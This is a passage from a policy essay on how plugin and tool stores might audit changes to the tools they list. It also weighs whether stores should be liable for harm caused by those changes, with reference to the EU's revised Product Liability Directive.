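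If a store re-certified every change, it would have to rely on developers to report changes to their servers. An audit could cover the server without delaying each repair, but it costs a hobbyist about as much as it costs a travel company. A store could audit only plugins that handle money, health records or email, and continue to use software checks alone for plugins such as a free unit converter.

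Making stores liable for harm would give them a reason to do more of this work. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this to a small extent for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects introduced by updates under its control. An online platform can also be liable in limited cases, such as when it leads consumers to believe that it supplies the product itself. But the directive only covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a traveller who merely paid too much for a room would get no compensation.

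There is a fair case for also making the store liable when a change to a tool causes harm. A store profits from a full catalogue, writes the rules and can often block a bad tool for everyone, while an injured user may never find the developer. But a store that had to pay for every harmful change would probably drop small developers first, including many honest ones, and some of them would move to marketplaces that review nothing. If a store were liable only for problems it knew about, it would have a reason not to look for them. A narrower duty could cover what the store controls, such as how quickly it investigates a credible report and blocks the tool.
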